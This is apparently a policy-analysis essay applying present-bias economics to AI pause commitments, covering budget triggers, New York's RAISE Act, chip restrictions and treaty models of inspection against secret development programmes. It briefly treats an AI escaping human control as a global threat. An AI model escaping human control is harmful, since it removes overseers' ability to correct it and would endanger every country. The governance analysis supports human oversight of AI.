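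The replacement, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, protected savings that Congress had just made instead of demanding savings later. It capped annual spending and required legislators to offset new tax cuts or benefits. Congress extended it twice, then in December 2002 cleared the record of tax cuts and benefits it had not offset, to prevent automatic spending cuts. The act still lasted twelve years, much longer than the original deficit targets. For AI, this suggests starting a modest slowdown first and then making it harder to loosen. A promise of a large slowdown later leaves the next legislature with a burden it can still avoid.

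### Laws that start later

A legislature can also pass a law now and delay its start. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a savings plan of this kind, in which workers agree to save part of their future pay rises. Nothing is due today, so β discounts the savings and their benefits equally and cancels out. Because the money comes from a rise, take-home pay does not fall. Workers can leave, but present bias helps keep them in the plan because they tend to put off the effort of leaving.

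Inertia does not protect government commitments in the same way, because companies that face the cost will lobby for a change and may even draft it. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to start. Governments could still copy another part of the plan by requiring AI companies to spend a rising share of their *new* computing power on safety research. This would slow the companies' growth without making them cut existing work.

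New York's RAISE Act shows how much a law can change before it takes effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and its duties were to begin 90 days after the bill became law.

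Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the original as in force from 19 March, eight days earlier. The final version removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. These changes followed pressure from the technology industry, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An earlier draft also required outside audits, but that requirement was dropped, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

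New York's law is not a clear case of preference reversal, because Hochul never endorsed the strict version without changes. It also doesn't fit the beta-delta model well. A present-biased government should accept a strict law that starts later, but New York both delayed and weakened its law. Disagreement over whether the ban was worth having is a simpler explanation.

New York's AI safety law is still on schedule. The state opened a registration website for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect. These duties would not slow AI, but the law could help enforce a company's own promise to slow down. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for not following it,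 so a company that had promised in its framework to pause at some threshold would risk a fine if it did not.

The fine is small, though. The law counts a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, and a company with that much revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. The law also lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could have dropped its 2023 pledge without violating the law.

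Illinois has passed a similar law, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A requirement for outside audits is expected to follow in 2028. Audits would make it easier to see whether a company had broken its own framework, but would not by themselves require a pause.

State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. A federal law could override state rules altogether, even if New York's legislature wanted to keep its own.

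### Discipline without an enforcer

Governments sometimes restrain themselves for years even though nobody can force them to. *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) explains how this could happen with budget deficits. In their model, each government overvalues spending during its own term but wants later governments to be careful. Only the government in office knows how badly it needs money. It stays within a deficit limit because breaking the limit would lead its successors to overspend too. When its needs are great enough, it breaks the limit anyway, and its successors then overspend until another crisis restores discipline.

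The same reasoning could support repeated slowdowns. Suppose a separate slowdown is due at every threshold, each with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 14, and any government that defers leads the next one to defer as well. A government with a β of 0.6 would avoid a loss of 1.6 today by deferring, but would forfeit the next slowdown, which it values at 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. It therefore goes ahead. If a recession raised today's cost to 13, deferring would save it 4.6, so it would defer and the next government would follow, even though today's slowdown would still be worthwhile on the long-run view.

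A government with a β of 0.8 would slow AI without any such threat, and so would its successor. This matches Halac and Yared's finding that governments alternate between discipline and overspending only if they are biased enough. They note that deficit-cutting in rich countries has tended to begin and end in recessions. For example, the United States and several European countries adopted budget reforms after the 2008 financial crisis and abandoned most of them after the 2020 recessions. The model could explain this pattern, but so could voters' changing priorities.

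Self-enforced discipline would be harder to establish for AI. No government has kept to a scheduled slowdown, so the first to face one has no record of restraint to protect, and a one-time pause would set little precedent for later ones. A government that deferred a pause because of a false alarm would damage its successors' discipline as much as one that deferred out of bias, since the successors could not tell which had happened. In the model, a crisis restores discipline, but a country can recover from a debt crisis and might not recover from an AI catastrophe.

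### Making restraint visible

Successors and voters can punish a broken promise only if they can see that it was broken. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Restraint in this sense differs from a pause, but both require others to believe what a government says it will do later. One method in the paper, tying hands, penalizes a government for breaking a promise but not for keeping it, as a deferral charge does.

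Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that also apply to a promised slowdown. One is that AI may make its owner so rich or powerful that today's penalties become trivial. If the cost and benefit of the slowdown tripled to 30 and 42, a government with a β of 0.6 would lose 4.8 by slowing down, and a charge of 1.6 would no longer offset the loss. Fines should therefore grow with AI revenue, unlike New York's fixed dollar amounts. The other is that the people in charge change, or change their minds, so a sincere signal from one government is weak evidence of what the next will do.

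They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Voters might care more about a promise made to protect them, but they might also welcome the immediate benefits of breaking it, as present-biased voters do in Bisin and colleagues' model.

Patell and Guest's alternative to penalties is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared choice difficult or impossible. The October 2026 proposal to replace training chips with chips that can only run existing models would be such a guarantee for a pause. A new government could not undo the replacement with a vote, because it would first have to make and install other chips. But the restriction would be just as hard to lift after a false alarm.

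### Comparing the devices

The table gives each device a deferral charge, which represents the penalty for deferring or undoing it and must be at least 1.6 for the device to work in the running example. Except for the 2.4, which is calculated, the entries are judgments based on the cases above.

| Device | Who can undo it | Effective deferral charge | Can it recognise a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
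| Agency with power to halt training | Legislature, or ministers through budgets and appointments | High for open repeal, low for gradual weakening | Yes, with good tests and staff |
| Trigger that carries skipped cuts forward (Medicare) | Legislature | Close to zero, the effort of one more short law | No |
| Trigger with automatic penalties (deficit targets) | Legislature or courts | High on paper, but limited by the cost of rewriting the law | Partly, through exceptions for war and recession |
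| Law with a delayed start (New York) | State legislature, Congress or courts | Low before it starts, and small fines afterwards | Depends on the tests it requires |
| Self-enforced discipline | Any government in office | 2.4 in the example, close to zero without a record of restraint | No |
| Public promise | The government that made it, or its successor | Embarrassment, of unknown size | Only if the public can judge the evidence |
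| Chips that cannot train new models | Whoever can make and install replacements | Probably the highest, because replacement takes time and money | No |

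## Would present-biased states sign and keep an AI pause treaty?

Under a treaty, unlike a domestic law, a foreign partner can respond if a government breaks its promise. A present-biased government may therefore sign a treaty more readily than a patient government would, especially if the duties begin after signing. In Harstad and Kessler's model of environmental treaties, this effect is large for local problems and small for global ones, and loss of control over AI would be a global problem.

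### Signing to bind a successor

In the model, each state decides in every period how much to cut its emissions. The cuts cost money immediately and reduce damage later, partly at home and partly abroad. If a government without a treaty makes an effort of 1 in its own term, it would like its successors to make an effort of 1/β, or about 1.67 if β is 0.6, but they will also choose 1. A treaty whose duties begin next period can close this gap, and the government that signs it bears none of the immediate cost.

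Treaty members choose the effort that is best for all of them together. Let e be the harm one state's emissions do to each other state, as a share of the harm they do at home. In a treaty with m members, each makes an effort of (1 + (m − 1)e)/β, so every new member raises the effort required of the others. A state that stays out benefits from the others' cuts without making any extra effort. If governments have no present bias, these assumptions lead to treaties of at most three states. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, points out that many real treaties are much larger.

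Present bias raises this limit. Comparing a state's payoff as the m-th member with its payoff outside, when the other m − 1 states go ahead without it, shows that it joins if

(1 − β)² ≥ e²(m − 1)(m − 3)

The left side reflects the value of binding successors, which is zero when β is 1. The right side reflects the burden of membership, net of the extra effort that joining draws from the others. It is zero for three members and grows quickly after that. Solving for m gives the largest possible treaty:

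m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β)²/e²)

Harstad and Kessler's 2024 draft and Harstad's chapter both print 1 − β² where this formula has (1 − β)². The draft's own payoffs lead to (1 − β)², but its appendix drops a term in the algebra. The error makes present bias look more helpful than it is. With β = 0.6 and e = 0.1, the printed formula allows ten members and the corrected one allows six.

| Harm to each other state, relative to harm at home (e) | No present bias | β = 0.6 | β = 0.3 |
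|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An AI system that escaped human control would probably threaten every country about equally, wherever it was trained, so e would be close to 1. At that value, a fourth member would join only if (1 − β)² were at least 3. It can never exceed 1, so no amount of present bias would enlarge the treaty. Present bias could help states cooperate on more local dangers from AI, such as failures in a country's own public services, although states also have less need of a treaty for those.

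A limit of three may matter less for AI than for the climate, since few states could train the most advanced models. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an agreement between the United States and China, without global enforcement, would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. The model behind the limit also assumes that a state's cuts do the same good whatever the others do, whereas a pause achieves much less if a rival carries on. A state has less reason to stay out if doing so would cause the others to give up, so the limit of three is probably too strict for AI.

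The governments in the model foresee their successors' bias. A naive government sees no value in binding its successors, so it behaves like one with no bias. A government that can already bind its successors at home also behaves like one with no bias. Harstad and Kessler think a treaty is often a better way to bind successors than a domestic promise, because a government that breaks a domestic promise can make a new one, whereas one that breaks a treaty has to win back its partners.

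In the model, the states with the most present bias gain the most from signing. Harstad and Kessler offer this as a reason democracies join more environmental treaties than autocracies do. By this reasoning, an American president has more to gain than China's leaders from binding successors, since China's leaders don't expect to lose office to a rival party. A treaty between the two countries would need to offer China something else, such as American restraint.

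A treaty can also help a government with no present bias, for the same reason as in the flood-plain example. In a version of Harstad's model where the harm is fully global, companies invest in cheaper ways to comply only if they believe the government will keep its promise, and a treaty makes them believe it. If the saving is large enough, a fourth state joins. In the earlier example, companies that expected a pause kept its cost at 10 instead of 16. For a danger as global as loss of control, this effect on investment seems a better reason than present bias to expect a larger treaty.

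### Treaties with the same duty for everyone

Some treaties require a fixed effort from each member, regardless of how many states join. The Ramsar Convention, for example, requires each member to list at least one wetland for protection. It began in 1975 with 23 members and now has 172. The standard model cannot explain why states join such treaties, because joining does not make other states do more.

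Present bias can explain it. Suppose a treaty requires every member to raise its effort by a fraction α above what it would do alone, starting next period. A government gains from signing if α is no more than

2(1 − β)/β

A government with a β of 0.6 accepts an increase of up to 133 percent. It prefers 67 percent, but it will accept twice that because the alternative is no increase. A government with a β of 0.8 accepts up to 50 percent, and one with no present bias refuses any increase. Since all the states in the model are alike, either all join or none do.

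Treaties with a fixed mandate have many members but may require little of each. Suppose there are ten states, β is 0.6 and the harm is fully global. The best level of effort for the group is about 16.7 times what each state would choose alone, but a fixed mandate can reach only 2.33 times that baseline. An AI treaty of this kind is more likely to set a common standard for testing models or protecting them from theft than to require a pause.

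These treaties should also survive the loss of a member, because no state joined to secure the others' effort. In Harstad and Kessler's 2025 version, this is why the Paris Agreement need not collapse if the United States leaves. An AI pause would be more fragile. For the racing planner in the earlier example, the benefit of slowing down falls from 14 to 8 when its rival keeps racing, so it would leave after its rival did.

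### Why a later start helps with signature

A government with a β of 0.6 values the slowdown in the running example at −1.6 if the treaty takes effect immediately and at +2.4 if it takes effect one period later. Harstad (2025) concludes more generally that treaties make the best use of domestic time inconsistency when they set future policies rather than present ones.

A delayed start matters more when the mandate is short. Suppose a government has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.9. If a fixed mandate is permanent, the government accepts an increase of up to 133 percent when the mandate begins next period and up to about 113 percent when it begins now. The difference is small because the first period is a small part of a mandate that lasts forever. If the mandate lasts for a single period, the government accepts the same 133 percent with a delayed start but refuses any increase that begins now. A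 temporary pause is closer to the second case, so its start date could decide whether governments sign.

Some treaties have used delayed starts. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country joined to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, gave developing countries a ten-year grace period. Present bias may not be the reason, since poorer countries also needed time to find affordable substitutes.

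If δ is 1, a short delay works as well as a long one, because β reduces all future payoffs equally. The treaty's start date therefore only has to fall just after the period its signers treat as the present.

### Treaties that governments sign and then leave

The government in office on the start date bears the burden immediately, as it would under a treaty that took effect on signing. In the permanent mandate example, every government would agree to an increase of 125 percent, but a successor that had to carry it out would prefer to leave, because its limit is about 113 percent. Harstad and Kessler's draft describes any mandate acceptable to governments as self-enforcing, on the grounds that leaving lowers the value of a state's future. This reasoning leaves out what a government saves in the current period by leaving.

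A treaty that lets members leave and rejoin freely would fail even at lower levels. Each government could leave for its own term and rejoin on behalf of its successors, as the naive planner does each time it sets a new date. To prevent this, members would have to refuse re-entry or charge for it.

For treaties that demand what is best for all members, Harstad and Kessler assume that a breach leads the other members to abandon the agreement with probability q. The treaty can hold only if β is greater than 1/δ − 1. Otherwise, no threat of retaliation is enough, because retaliation comes later and the government gives it little weight. The table applies their condition to two states facing a fully global danger and shows how large q has to be.

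| Present bias | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 1) | 56 percent | 71 percent |
| β = 0.6 | 43 percent | 80 percent |
| β = 0.3 | 46 percent | The treaty fails |
| β = 0.1 | The treaty fails | The treaty fails |

A moderate bias makes the treaty easier to keep when δ is 0.9 but harder to keep when δ is 0.7. The bias can help because a government that breaks the treaty also loses its means of binding its successors, which a biased government values. A period in this model is the time the other members take to respond to a breach, so slow detection has the same effect as a low δ.

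In the running example, a government loses 1.6 by slowing down today. Retaliation one period later must therefore cause it a loss of at least 2.7 to deter it from breaking the treaty. If its partner would notice a breach only one time in three, that loss must be at least 8.

Tying the treaty to trade could make retaliation stronger. Harstad proposes trade agreements whose tariffs depend on the partner's policy. For example, the European Union would charge no tariffs while its partner protected its forests, but would restore tariffs if protection weakened. The threat is credible because no later renegotiation could make both sides better off. Harstad's calibration for the agreement between the EU and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, suggests that an ordinary deal could expand farmland by 5 percent, while one with contingent tariffs would not expand it at all. An AI treaty could use access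 to chips or cloud computing instead of tariffs, unless the partner could make its own chips by the time access was cut off.

### Why a government might prefer a weak treaty

In Harstad and Kessler's model, the signer wants a treaty that its successors cannot escape. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, reach a less hopeful conclusion by considering the next election. They argue that leaders who want to be re-elected tend to negotiate treaties that promise more than the leaders otherwise would and lack the means to ensure that states fully comply.

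Harstad's chapter explains the logic with two parties and a typical voter. Suppose an AI pause falls due after the election, and carrying it out would then mean a net loss of 1 for a cautious party, 2 for the voter and 4 for a reluctant party. If the treaty's penalty for a breach is 5, both parties will comply, so the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer either. If the penalty is 3, the voter wants the country to comply, but only the cautious party would. A cautious incumbent therefore gains votes by negotiating a penalty of 3 instead of 5.

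A reluctant incumbent can use the same strategy with a penalty of 1.5. The cautious party would still comply, but the voter would now rather break the treaty and accept the penalty, and so votes for the reluctant party. Both incumbents do best with a treaty that the next government may or may not keep.

Battaglini and Harstad present preliminary evidence from environmental agreements that fits their theory. The theory suggests that a signature doesn't prove a government wants to bind its successors. The inspections and penalties the government accepted are better evidence, since a leader who wanted a binding treaty would have pushed for both. A leader with no election to win would sign a strong treaty or none, rather than a weak one.

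### Two timetables for an AI treaty

Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the pause would start years after the agreement. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities.

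Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, argue against waiting. Their draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would apply to models that companies have already surpassed, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody could keep AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

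Scher and colleagues give several reasons for acting early. The longer states wait, the more chips there will be, spread among more owners, and the easier it will be to make chips outside today's concentrated supply chain. AI that speeds up AI research could also leave little time to react. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing trains a more capable model each year, so a fixed limit on computing allows more dangerous models the later it begins.

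In the running example, Plan A's pause is worth +2.4 to the government that signs and MIRI's halt is worth −1.6. That comparison oversimplifies both plans. Plan A's agreement may impose costs well before the pause, and MIRI's proposal includes a staged version that builds up to the full restrictions. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. If they are right that the danger is extinction, the benefit of a halt so far exceeds its cost that a β of 0.6 would not stop a government that believed them from signing.

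The people who sign Plan A might not be the ones who carry it out. An American president who took office in January 2029 would have to win re-election in 2032 to still be in office in 2035. For any president in 2035, the drawbacks of pausing would be immediate and most of the benefits would come later, so that president would need a reason not to ask for another two years before the pause began.

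### How long a pause could last

Even governments with no present bias might be unable to sustain a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That share shrinks as the follower closes the gap, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The leader would have that long to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

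Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. If the follower started 12 months into the pause, it would need 8.6 months to catch up, and if it started after 24 months, it would need 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, but the leader has much less time to respond.

Inspections must make cheating worth no more than complying. In the model, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1 and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of being caught deters cheating by lowering the expected value of a secret advance to 2.5. But as the time to respond shrinks, inspections must become more intensive to keep the chance at 32 percent, and neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains from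 avoiding a race. The required spending reaches 1.5 when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
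| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, which raises the value of cooperating and makes cheating less tempting. The figure for cheaper inspections reflects a limit of the model more than of the agreement, because the example assumes a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 a cheat could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

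These dates are sensitive to the payoffs, which were chosen rather than estimated. When Gan used the scenario's own risks, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a pause could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Plan A's 60-month pause would run past every date in the table. It would need much cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

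The governments in Gan's model do not discount the future, and adding present bias shortens the pause sharply. Countries pay for inspections at the start, but the gain from avoiding a race comes later. A government with a β of 0.6 values that gain of 1.5 at 0.9, so it will spend no more than 0.9 on inspections. The effect is the same as making inspections two thirds more expensive. The pause would then require a follower that needs at least 11.5 months to catch up, and it could hold for less than two months. If governments settled the inspection budget one period ahead, β would apply to the cost as well as the gain, and the pause could again hold until month 18.9.

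### What happens between signature and start

Gan counts the time a pause can hold from the start of the pause, so a long wait after signature does not use any of it up. But the wait can still change how long the pause can hold. If China had as much computing power as the United States by 2035, it could catch a halted American programme in 4.4 months even if it were still six months behind, and no pause could hold at the baseline cost of inspections. If the two countries were also equal in capability, a pause could hold for 12.4 months if a cheat needed a one-year lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it could not hold at all if a six-month lead were enough.

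Six years would also give inspectors time to develop better methods. If these halved the cost of inspections, then in the model a pause between a leader and a follower with equal computing power could at least begin. But a present-biased government is likely to put off paying for inspectors, just as it puts off the slowdown. A treaty that delayed both would reach its start date without the means to check compliance.

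The treaty could avoid this by delaying the pause but starting inspections immediately. In the running example, a sophisticated government would accept an immediate cost of up to 2.4 for a treaty that bound its successor, if it had no other way to do so. Counting chips and auditing data centres would cost far less than halting development, so they might fall within that limit. A naive government would see less reason to accept the cost.

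A shorter wait would help too. If governments treat each term of office as one period, and an American president signed in 2029, a pause starting in 2033 would be as easy to agree to as one starting in 2035. Starting in 2033 would give computing power two fewer years to spread, though AI might not yet have reached the level at which Plan A proposes stopping.
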